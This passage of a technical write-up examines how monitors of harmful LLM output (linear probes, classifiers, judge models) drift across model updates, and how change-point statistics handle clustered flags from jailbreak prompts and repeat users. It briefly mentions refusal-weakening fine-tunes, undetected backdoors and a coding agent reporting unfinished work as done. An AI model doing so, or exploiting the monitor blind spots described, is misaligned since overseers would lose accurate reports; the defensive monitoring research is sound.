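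Some studies measure severity instead of counting harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports average harmfulness scores of 0.20 to 0.30 for three models after one pass through Dolly, a substantial increase for each. Such an average can rise because more answers are harmful or because the harmful ones are worse, so it can't be converted into a rate.

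### From test prompts to ordinary traffic

A ratio measured on harmful requests is a poor guide to the ratio in ordinary traffic, where such requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is openly harmful and an update raises compliance with those requests from 0.7% to 34%. Harmful outputs from these requests then rise from 0.7 to 34 per 100,000 requests overall. If other traffic produces another 30 per 100,000 both before and after the update, the total rises from about 31 to 64, a ratio of 2.1, compared with 49 on the test prompts.

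Test prompts can also understate a shift. A model that already complies with 24.3% of the test requests can get at most 4.1 times worse, because compliance can't exceed 100%, while a rate of 32 per 100,000 has no such limit in practice. Rare events are also more sensitive to small changes in a model's tendencies. For example, suppose each prompt has a normally distributed score for how close it comes to producing harm, and the update raises every score by half a standard deviation. A harmful-output rate of 24% on test prompts would then rise to 42%, a ratio of 1.7, while a rate of 32 per 100,000 in traffic would rise to about 178 per 100,000, a ratio of 5.6. Nobody knows whether real models behave like this, but the example shows that a small ratio on hard prompts doesn't rule out a large one elsewhere.

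A set of harmful requests also leaves out harm that arises in harmless conversations, such as a coding agent reporting unfinished work as done. Richter and colleagues note that their test could similarly miss a highly isolated change such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

The ratios measured in live traffic are smaller than most of those in the table. Williams and colleagues found that rates of sexual content, harassment, violent wrongdoing and self-harm changed by factors of 0.56 to 2.2 from one GPT-5 version to the next. Those versions were finished releases from a company that tests for these harms, whereas Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their models without any safety data. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models should probably expect shifts closer to those Cao and colleagues found.

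Researchers can sometimes control for the mix of live requests after the fact. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compared safety scores by model version in 14,420 real health conversations from four countries. The versions ranked in the same order after adjustment for country and subject, and among conversations from the same users. This makes it less likely that differences in users' questions explain the ranking, but each user still spoke to the different models at different times.

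### A frozen probe on an updated model

A probe is more exposed to updates than other flaggers because it reads numbers that the updated model computes. Shire and Kim trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model but kept the same probe and threshold. Their main results cover 18 cases from 16 public updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset. They counted a case as a failure if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

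Eleven of the 18 cases failed, ten of them through extra false positives. The worst case, the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier, came from converting Mistral 7B v0.1 from a raw text predictor into a chat model. The probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, went from 0.917 to 0.911 in the worst case, and no other case moved by more.

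Both can happen at once because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order of the prompts stays the same, but many harmless ones cross the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would take that rate to 15%. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In the nine updates of Shire and Kim's second phase, the new mean and spread accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases (each a probe at one layer of a model). The new mean alone did so in 73.0%.

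Most of the failures came from turning a base model into a chat model, which a company would rarely do to a live service. Eight of the updates replaced one chat model with another, and only two of those failed. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, false positives rose by a factor of 2.3, although the standard text around each prompt also changed. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, false positives fell to about a twentieth, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who watched only the flags might have concluded that users were sending far fewer harmful prompts.

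Safety training can disturb a probe more than general training does. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model on three datasets for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the probe's false-positive rate was off its target by an average factor of about 1.6 across the model's layers with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Cao and colleagues found that Alpaca weakened refusals in every chat model they tuned with it. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that a safety update might cause a jump in flags, while a general update that makes the outputs worse might barely disturb the probe.

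All of these probes read prompts, so if users send the same prompts before and after an update, a change in a probe's flag rate reflects only the probe, not what the new model writes. It is reasonable to infer that a probe on outputs would have the same problem, since it would read the same kind of internal numbers. Its flag rate would then mix real changes in the outputs with changes in the probe, and Bayesian blocks could not separate the two. A rise from 1.01% to 15.12%, whatever its cause, would exceed a penalty of 6 within a few dozen checks, and the boundary would fall on the date of the update.

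A probe's sensitivity after an update also depends on which token it reads. Cao and colleagues froze their probes and tested them after the fine-tunes that weakened refusal. The probes missed at most 3% of harmful requests when reading the last word of the user's request, but a median of 39% when reading the last formatting token before the answer. A probe at the formatting token would lose sensitivity just as the model became more compliant. If it caught every harmful request before the update and 61% afterwards, a doubling of harmful requests would look like a 22% rise. The probes at the last word held up better than many of Shire and Kim's, perhaps because Cao and colleagues' harmless requests were very easy to tell from the harmful ones.

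### Checking the threshold without labels

Shire and Kim's check for a shifted threshold needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold $T$ and runs them through the updated model. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the values after it. The estimated ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one is

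$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim tested the formula on probes at many layers of the models in the first phase of their study. It caught 91.8% of the failures and cleared 89.8% of the rest, while a rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the failures. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well as the formula, catching 93.6% and clearing 88.6%. Both methods make errors partly because 1% of 1,000 prompts is only ten, and a count that small varies a good deal by chance.

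Setting a new threshold from the same prompts' new scores brought false positives back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in the nine cases with reported results. It doesn't restore the old catch rate. In the worst case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 79.1% after it with the old threshold, but 35.1% with the new one. Flags on harmful prompts would therefore fall by about a ninth from before the update, even if the prompts didn't change. The stored prompts also have to resemble current harmless traffic. All the tests used open models of at most 9 billion parameters.

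### Frozen text classifiers and judging models

A text classifier that reads only the finished output avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on the deployed model's internal numbers, but it can still react to a change in writing style. In an experiment in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote outputs in different styles, with almost no effect on human judgements of harm. In a storytelling style, the share of harmful outputs that a classifier missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Bullet points slightly improved all the classifiers. If an update moved a model towards a storytelling style, a classifier that used to catch 80% of harmful outputs might catch only 56%, and correct flags would fall by 30% while the harm stayed the same.

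Judging models are also stricter with some models' writing than with others'. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had two judges grade the same 3,534 medical answers. GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 did not, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano did not. The gap between the judges' unsafe rates was 54 percentage points for answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash but under 5 points for answers by Grok 4.3. If a company switched between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, the change in its flagged-output rate would depend heavily on which judge it used, even with both judges frozen.

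### When the flagger gets its own update

The flagger may itself be a language model behind a third-party API, and its provider may update it on a different day from the deployed model. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) tested successive versions of GPT-3.5 on labeling 1,000 online comments, of which 41 were toxic. With the simplest prompt, a silent update in 2023 lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1%. If every error was a wrong label, the false-positive rate must have risen from at most 24% to at least 30%. With a prompt that included two worked examples, the same update improved accuracy.

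Recent judges still shift, and not always towards strictness. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judging models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3, but the difference on the main set of proposals was small enough to be chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote specific comments on each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that severity shifted in all five version changes it tested on essay marking, and that the direction varied even within one family of models. None of these judges was looking for harm, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to a flagger.

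Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. The operator first checks whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, which would make the judge unusable for that task. If they haven't, the operator checks whether the order of the items has changed by more than the judge's own random variation. If it has, old items need new scores. If only the general level has moved, the operator can convert old scores to the new scale. Even this mildest change is enough to create a false boundary in the flag rate, because a fixed threshold on a shifted scale flags a different share of outputs.

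### What flagger error does to the rate

Let $h$ be the harmful-output rate, $s$ the share of harmful outputs that the flagger catches, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The flagged-output rate is

$$p = s\,h + f\,(1-h).$$

Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and that the flagger catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 outputs, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 999, so the flagged-output rate is 1.08%. If the number of harmful outputs doubles, the flagger correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 998, and the rate rises to 1.16%.

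| | Harmful outputs | Caught | False positives | Flagged-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.1% | 80% | 1.0% | 1.08% |
| Harm doubles | 0.2% | 80% | 1.0% | 1.16% |
| False positives rise by a tenth | 0.1% | 80% | 1.1% | 1.18% |
| Harm doubles, catch rate halves | 0.2% | 40% | 1.0% | 1.08% |
| Harm doubles, false positives rise by a tenth | 0.2% | 80% | 1.1% | 1.26% |

A small change in the flagger therefore affects the flagged rate more than a doubling of harm does, and a drop in the catch rate can hide the doubling completely. In the failures Shire and Kim describe, false positives at least doubled or halved, which is a far larger change than the tenth in the table.

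A flagger's errors slow detection even when the flagger itself doesn't change. With a long baseline and a penalty of 6, an error-free flagger would reveal the doubling in the rate of harmful outputs after about 16,000 outputs. The flagger in the example would need about 210,000, because the doubling raises its flagged-output rate by only 7%. False positives cause nearly all of the extra delay. A flagger that caught 80% of harmful outputs with no false positives would need about 19,000.

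*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) gives the algebra for a judge that makes almost no false positives. The flagged rate is then close to $s\,h$, the judge's sensitivity times the true rate. Dividing one flagged rate by another cancels $s$, so missed cases barely affect the ratio. The judge's false-positive rate was at most about 1.5%, in data where it flagged around 11% of responses. If the harmful-output rate were 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce far more false flags than true ones. The cancellation also requires $s$ to be the same for both rates, and an update may change it.

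### Correcting the rate

An analyst who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve the equation for the harmful-output rate:

$$h = \frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language models used as judges. In the example, it turns 1.08% back into 0.1% and 1.16% into 0.2%. When harm is rare, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the estimate is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If $f$ is really 1%, an analyst who assumes 0.9% gets an estimate of 0.23% before the update instead of 0.1%, and one who assumes 1.1% gets a negative estimate.

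Measuring $f$ accurately enough takes many labels. With 10,000 hand-checked harmless outputs, its standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the harmful-output rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then small. It adds that using one calibration for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Reusing a calibration after an update therefore assumes that the judge's errors have not changed, which is much of what needs to be tested.

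Calibrating separately for each condition avoids the assumption but leaves fewer labels for each calibration. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two conditions separately gave an interval for their difference of −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so even the sign of the difference was uncertain. No correction can help if the flagger flags nothing, because the formula has no flags to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a production system that caught only about 20% of known kinds of defect and, in one set of conversations, flagged none at all.

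### Rescoring stored outputs

A company can test directly whether the flagger changed, without estimating its errors. It keeps a sample of outputs from before the update and runs both the old and new flaggers on it. Because the outputs are identical, any difference in the number of flags comes from the flagger. Running both flaggers on outputs from the new model as well gives four rates. In the table's last example, the old flagger would mark 1.08% of the old outputs and 1.16% of the new ones, while the new flagger would mark 1.18% and 1.26%. The company could attribute 0.08 percentage points of the total rise to the outputs and 0.10 to the flagger.

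This comparison needs no human labels, so the sample can be large. Suppose the new flagger adds 300 flags among 100,000 stored outputs and drops 200. The net rise of 100 is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, since only the 500 changed flags contribute random variation. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of $0.00156 a call for a strong judge, so 100,000 judgements cost $156. If the flagger is a probe, the company would have to run the stored text through both the old and the new model, so it needs to keep the old one.

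Li's method detects unannounced changes to a judge. The operator collects about 200 items with human labels and has the current judge rescore one of them after every five items of live traffic. Since these items never change, only a change in the judge can move its scores away from the human ones, and a betting test checks for this. In simulated streams, the test detected a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 items. With 50 labelled items rescored a quarter as often, the test detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

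Li also made a judge stricter by changing its prompt, which made the product look worse than it was. When a drop in quality set off the main alarm, the method waited up to 300 items to see whether the labelled items had moved too. It correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. Li's judges graded the quality of every answer, and the version switch moved their average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two hundred labelled items would be far too few to detect a rise in false positives from 1% to 1.1%, which would add 0.2 flags on average.

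### Labelling a random sample by hand

Rescoring old outputs can't show whether a frozen flagger misclassifies outputs in the new model's style, because the old outputs don't have that style. To check for this, people have to label outputs from both models, ideally without knowing which model produced each one.

A simple random sample is inefficient when harm is rare, because 1,000 outputs at a rate of 0.1% contain about one harmful output. Sampling from the flagged outputs is far better. In the example, 7.4% of flags are genuine before the update and 13.8% are genuine after harm doubles. If reviewers label 500 random flags from each period, they should find about 37 genuine flags before the update and about 69 after, a difference of 3.3 standard deviations. Multiplying the share of flags that are genuine by the flagged-output rate gives the rate of confirmed flags, which rises from 0.08%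 to 0.16% and isn't affected by changes in the flagger's false positives.

The missed outputs are harder to study. About one unflagged output in 5,000 is harmful in the example, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain no harmful ones. The company could instead sample outputs that scored just below the flagger's threshold, or use a second, more sensitive flagger to find candidates. Without one of these checks, a rise in confirmed flags could still mean that the flagger has become better at catching harm.

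Bayesian blocks also needs fewer outputs to detect the doubling when it uses confirmed flags. With a long baseline, the evidence for the doubling would exceed the penalty for adding a block after about 19,000 outputs from the new model, compared with about 210,000 for raw flags. Reviewers would have to read about 225 flags from those 19,000 outputs, about 31 of them genuine, and enough older flags to establish the previous rate.

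## Traffic records: flags that arrive in clusters

Bayesian blocks could report a boundary that no update caused, even if the flagger never changed and reviewers confirmed every flag. The method treats each flag as separate evidence about the rate, but several flags can come from one person in one conversation, and the later ones may add little information about the model beyond the first.

### Why the flags have to be independent

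The likelihood used to compute a block's fitness multiplies one factor for each output, which is correct only if a flag on one output doesn't change the chance of a flag on another. Scargle and colleagues compare independent events to darts thrown at random along a line. Darts with magnets on them would still land at random, but they would cluster.

Adding up block scores also assumes that flags are independent. If a flag just before a boundary makes a flag just after it more likely, the second block's score depends on what happened in the first. Scargle and colleagues set this possibility aside because their search only works if scores add up. For flagged outputs, this is probably the smaller problem, because a conversation lasts minutes and a block lasts days, so few conversations straddle a boundary. The larger problem is that every flag inside a block gets full weight.

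Flags can be independent even if their rate changes. If an update doubles the rate of harassment, the flags come closer together, but each can still be independent of the others. A burst from one persistent user also brings flags closer together, and the flags' positions alone aren't enough to tell which of the two happened.

### Conversations, accounts and copied prompts

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the best public record of repeated use. The researchers offered free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, or about five per address. The average conversation had 2.5 turns, 41% had more than one, and 3.7% had more than ten, so a single conversation could produce several flags.

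Users also copied prompts from one another. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model past its safety training, and found that many were exact copies of prompts circulating online. A reply counted as toxic if either of two classifiers flagged it.

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
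| Second | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| Third | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| Fourth | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| Fifth | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Sixth | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| Seventh | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

The most common prompt therefore led to about 2,400 flagged replies from at most 211 people, or more than eleven each on average. Treating those replies as independent events would greatly overstate the evidence.

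Copied prompts still account for only a small part of the flags in WildChat. The seven prompts together produced about 5,100 flagged replies, roughly 3% of all replies that either classifier flagged. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) got a similar figure with a different method. They ran a sample of WildChat prompts through a Mistral model, read the 1,200 that produced toxic output, and found 54 reusable jailbreaks, or 4.5%. Long conversations and returning users may well cause more clustering than copied prompts do, although neither study counts flags per conversation.

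*JailbreaksOverTime* covers February to December 2023, but its monthly counts can't show whether jailbreaks arrived in bursts, because Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks by drawing ten prompts for each day according to votes on a website where people shared them. The votes do show that a few prompts became popular one after another. If people used the prompts roughly as they voted, a newly popular prompt would cause a cluster of flags across many accounts that lasted for weeks.

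### How clusters multiply the gain

Suppose that every offending conversation produces exactly $c$ flags, all in the same block. A block of $T$ outputs with $N$ offending conversations then has $cN$ flags, and its fitness is

$$f(cN,T) = cN\,(\ln cN - \ln T) = c\,f(N,T) + cN \ln c.$$

Summed over all the blocks, the last term equals $c \ln c$ times the total number of offending conversations. That total is the same wherever the blocks are cut, so the term doesn't affect the gain. The gain calculated from flags is therefore exactly $c$ times the gain calculated from conversations.

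The penalty hardly rises to compensate. Under Scargle and colleagues' formula, it increases by $0.478 \ln c$, or 0.66 when $c$ is 4.

For example, suppose a service has 50 offending conversations in 1,000,000 outputs before an update, and 20 in the next 250,000. If the rate never changed, we would expect 14 of the 70 conversations to fall after the update. By chance alone, 20 or more would fall after the update about one time in eighteen. The table shows the method's results for this record when each conversation counts once and when each contributes four flags.

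| | Counting conversations | Counting flags |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000,000 outputs | 50 | 200 |
| Next 250,000 outputs | 20 | 80 |
| Gain | 1.47 | 5.87 |
| Penalty | 4.73 | 5.39 |
| Split | No | Yes |

The flags pass the penalty even though the two periods differ only by chance. Searching the whole record makes a false boundary more likely, because the search can pick the position where chance produces the largest gain. By the penalty formula, the false-alarm probability rises from a nominal 5% to about 45% when each of 70 conversations produces two flags. With four flags per conversation, a false boundary is almost certain.

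Real clusters vary in size, and the large ones account for most of the inflation in the average gain. For a boundary at a fixed position, chance inflates that gain by a factor equal to the mean of the squared cluster sizes divided by the mean size. If 90 conversations produce one flag each and ten produce 11 each, the mean is two flags per conversation, but the factor is 6.5.

A very large cluster can also form its own block. At 50,000 checked outputs a day, about 350 outputs are checked during a ten-minute conversation. Suppose the conversation contains ten evenly spaced flags, in a record that averages one flag per 5,000 outputs. Putting the middle eight flags in their own block would raise the fitness by about 31, well above the penalty of about 10.5 for the two extra boundaries. An analyst would probably recognise a nine-minute block as one user's conversation, but a boundary produced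 by dozens of four-flag conversations looks like any other boundary.

### False boundaries in other correlated records

Most research on this problem concerns measurements taken at regular intervals, such as yearly temperatures. A series is *autocorrelated* when each value tends to resemble the ones before it. Daily flag counts would be autocorrelated if users returned on successive days or a prompt spread over several weeks.

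Shi, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Comparison of Single and Multiple Changepoint Techniques for Time Series Data* that a correlation of only 0.25 between neighbouring values can distort conclusions about change-points. In the simplest model, where each value carries over a fraction $\rho$ of the previous deviation, autocorrelation multiplies the variance of a long total by $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. This factor is about 1.7 for a correlation of 0.25 and 4 for 0.6, so a correlation of 0.6 inflates the variance as much as four flags per conversation does.

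*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this from about 4,000 measurements of rock in a borehole. A standard method that assumed independent noise reported far too many changes of rock layer. Raising the penalty to allow for autocorrelation removed many of them but still left too many.

Methods designed for correlated data can fail too. *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (2020) simulated 1,000 series in each of several settings, including some with no change. It reports that competing methods far exceeded their intended false-alarm rates in some settings, while its own method almost never raised a false alarm. The inventors of the winning method ran the comparison, but it is still a good reason to test any correction on simulated records before relying on it.

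These errors may affect the estimated position of a real change less than the decision that one occurred. According to *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022), a wrong model of the noise mostly affects how high the threshold should be, and affects estimates of location less. But all the methods compared in *Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) located changes less precisely when the data were autocorrelated.

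Sometimes a real shift is the better explanation even after allowing for correlation. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, compared shifts and correlation as explanations for the pattern in 362 years of central England temperatures. They preferred a model with independent errors and a change to faster warming in the late 1980s over models in which correlation explained the pattern. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), by contrast, discusses a global record in which allowing for correlation left too little evidence for a surge in the warming rate after 1974. A company with one year of flags would have far less data to choose between the two explanations.

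Astronomers often run Bayesian blocks on sources whose brightness is correlated over time, but no known study reports the method's false-alarm rate under those conditions. Wagner, Burd and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical properties of flux variations in blazar light curves*, used it to pick out flares in blazars, galaxies with a jet pointed towards Earth. They also found that an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process could describe the daily brightness records. In such a process, brightness fluctuates randomly while drifting back towards its average, so there are no abrupt change-points. The blocks may still summarise the flares usefully, but their edges need not mark times when the galaxy itself changed.

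*Ornstein-Uhlenbeck parameter extraction from light curves of Fermi-LAT observed blazars* (2020) applied Bayesian blocks to simulated records of this kind and to real ones. The test on simulated records is the right one for a company to copy, because correlated variation alone produces any boundaries in them.

A simulation with a constant rate is a weaker test. *X-ray Variability of Mrk 421 in 2025 January* (2026) ran the method on 200 simulated records of a source with constant brightness and typically found one or two blocks, compared with 27 in the real data. Chance and gaps in the observations therefore can't explain the 27 blocks, but a correlated process without change-points might. Similarly, a company that set the penalty by scattering its flags at random couldn't rule out correlation between flags as the cause of the blocks it found.

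### Counting conversations or accounts

The simplest remedy is to count each flagged conversation once. In the example, this brings the gain back to 1.47 and removes the false boundary. Detection also seems slower. With a long baseline, detecting a doubling of the rate takes about 250,000 outputs when counting conversations and about 70,000 when counting flags, but the lower figure comes from counting the same evidence four times.

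In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) classed a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model wrote something toxic, and found 36,288 among 2.2 million conversations. This definition has a serious gap for monitoring updates because it classes a conversation as normal if the model responds to a harmless request with something toxic. An update that caused such replies would not raise the count.

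Even with a better definition, a count of conversations ignores how many harmful outputs each one contains. If an update doubled the flags per offending conversation without adding offending conversations, the count would stay the same. Longer conversations can also distort the results. If the average conversation grew from 2.5 outputs to 3, the share with at least one flag could rise by up to 20% with no change in the rate per output. Keeping outputs as the measure of exposure reduces this problem but doesn't fully remove it when flags cluster.

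Counting accounts also deals with people who come back. But counting each account only once in the whole record creates a new bias. The most persistent offenders are counted early, so the rate drifts down and a rise after an update is partly hidden. Counting each account once a day is a reasonable compromise, although someone who returns every day for a month still contributes 30 events. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people. Zhao and colleagues could identify users only by IP address and browser details, and some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

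Sampling can prevent much of the clustering before any analysis. If a company checks a random fraction $q$ of its outputs, an inflation factor $D$ falls to $1 + q(D-1)$. A company that can check 100,000 outputs could draw them from 10 million, reducing a factor of 4 to 1.03. Grading only the last assistant turn, as Williams and colleagues did, also helps because it allows at most one flag per conversation. However, most harmful outputs go unchecked, and a smaller service may need to check everything to get enough flags.

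### Allowing for extra variation in the fitness

A company can instead keep counting flags and use a fitness function that expects them to vary more.

The quickest version divides every gain by the inflation factor, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by it. An analyst can estimate the factor by dividing the variance of the daily flag counts by their mean, using days with equal exposure and no known change. In simulations by Romano and colleagues, raising the penalty worked well up to a correlation of about 0.5, then became less accurate. For live monitoring, *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) compared a higher threshold with a direct correction for the extra variance. At a correlation of 0.25, the two had similar false-positive rates and detection delays in one of its settings.

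A negative binomial model builds the extra variation into the likelihood. Its variance is $\mu + \mu^2/k$ for a mean count of $\mu$, so a smaller $k$ allows more clustering. For a block of $m$ equal days with $X$ flags in total, and with terms that don't affect the cuts left out, the fitness is

$$f(X,m) = X \ln\frac{\mu}{\mu+k} + mk \ln\frac{k}{\mu+k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{X}{m}.$$

At 50,000 outputs a day, the example has 200 flags in the first 20 days and 80 in the next five. Setting $k$ to 3.73 makes the variance four times the mean and lowers the gain from 5.87 to 1.38, which is close to the value for conversations.

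Both corrections need an estimate from a period when the flag rate didn't change. Thirty days of counts give the inflation factor to within about 26% at best, and an unnoticed shift during those days would make the estimate too high and hide later changes. Neither correction deals with clusters that last longer than a day, since both treat the days as independent. Counting flags by week would help, but then the method could place boundaries only between weeks.

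Counting conversations is also more sensitive than counting flags when cluster sizes vary widely. With 90 single flags and ten groups of eleven, there are twice as many flags as conversations, but the gain that flags produce by chance is inflated 6.5 times. After a correction for this, detecting the same shift takes about three times as many outputs with flags as with conversations.

### Flags that raise the chance of more flags

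A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, describes the clustering itself. Each flag temporarily raises the rate of further flags:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha\beta\, e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the background rate, $t_i$ are the positions of earlier flags, $\alpha$ is the average number of flags that each flag directly triggers, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect fades. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, each background flag starts a cluster that averages four flags, including itself. The inflation factor over long periods is then $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, or 16. It would be only 4 if every cluster had exactly four flags, but cluster sizes vary widely.

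With this model, an analyst could look for changes in $\mu$ alone, which is closer than the total rate to what an update would alter. But flags before a boundary still affect the rate after it, so the total score is no longer the sum of separate block scores and the usual dynamic programme doesn't apply. Romano and colleagues had the same difficulty with autocorrelated measurements and solved it with a new programme that stores the best score for every possible current level of the signal, instead of a single best score. An analyst could also ignore the link across boundaries. Romano and colleagues report that an earlier method that did this often found two consecutive changes where there was only one, though the effect should be small if clusters last minutes and blocks last weeks.

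A model of clustering can also hide a real change by treating it as clustering. *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* reports that in its tests, models fitted without the change-points overestimated the correlation to compensate, and the model comparison then often favoured no change. In a Hawkes model, a lasting rise in flags could likewise push up the estimate of $\alpha$. Fixing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at values estimated from an earlier period avoids this, but assumes that the update didn't change how users behave after a harmful reply.

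### Setting the penalty with whole accounts

A company can leave the fitness function unchanged and choose a penalty that allows for clusters. It takes the record from a period without updates and shifts all of each account's flags by the same random amount of time, moving any that run past the end to the beginning. This breaks any link with particular dates but preserves the clusters. The company then calibrates the penalty on records shifted this way, using the usual method, for example to a 5% false-alarm probability.

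With 70 independent conversations of four flags each, the penalty should be about 19, four times the value for conversations. That is similar to JUNO's thresholds, which are high for the same reason.

Moving accounts is safer than bootstrapping them, because drawing an account twice would duplicate its flags at the same positions and create spurious blocks.

The procedure needs account identifiers and a long enough period with no real change. WildChat would be a poor choice because its rate of toxic replies fell sharply in June 2023. The result also depends heavily on the few most active accounts, so a company should repeat the procedure without the largest one and see how much the penalty changes. The procedure moves each account separately, which destroys any clustering *between* accounts. If hundreds of people try a copied prompt in the same week, their flags are scattered over the whole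 record and the penalty comes out too low. The company could move everyone who used the same prompt as one group, but it would first have to find the copies, including those that users had reworded.

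## Traffic records: rates that move without an update

Bayesian blocks assumes that the flag rate stays constant between change-points. On a live service the rate is seldom constant, even when the model stays the same and every flag comes from a different person. People send more requests in the afternoon than at night, which changes the number of flags per hour. They also ask for different things at different times, which changes the number of flags per output. Measuring flags per output instead of per hour therefore corrects for changes in traffic volume but not for changes in what people ask for.

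### Four traces of real traffic

Companies rarely publish records of flagged outputs, but several have released traces, which are logs of when requests reached their models. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses requests to twelve models on Alibaba's cloud. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) follows a platform where customers use public models or run private ones. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses requests from a global marketplace for computing power. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers requests to a regional provider of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, which had over 3,000 users.

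The usual measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It equals 1 for a Poisson process, and a higher value means requests bunch together.

| Trace | Size and period | Burstiness | Daily cycle | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 3.54 billion requests, 4 months | Coefficient often above 1, changing from day to day | Afternoon peak, early-morning low | 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of one model's requests |
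| Nixon and colleagues | 6.12 billion requests, April 2025 to April 2026 | Coefficient above 1 for most models | Peak in the afternoon and evening (UTC), less traffic at weekends | Most models got most of their traffic from few users |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.48 billion requests, 4 months | Busiest 5% of seconds had 9.5–18% of an hour's requests | Not pronounced in volume | No client identifiers |
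| Wang and colleagues | 10.31 million requests, 213 days | Varies sharply between 20-minute windows | Chat peaks in working hours, automated traffic is irregular | Not reported |

Burstiness changes over time. Requests to Alibaba's largest general model came in bursts on Monday and Tuesday but arrived fairly steadily by Thursday, while requests to a role-playing model were steady throughout the day studied. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, busy periods tended to follow busy periods, which could produce many false boundaries in a record measured in hours.

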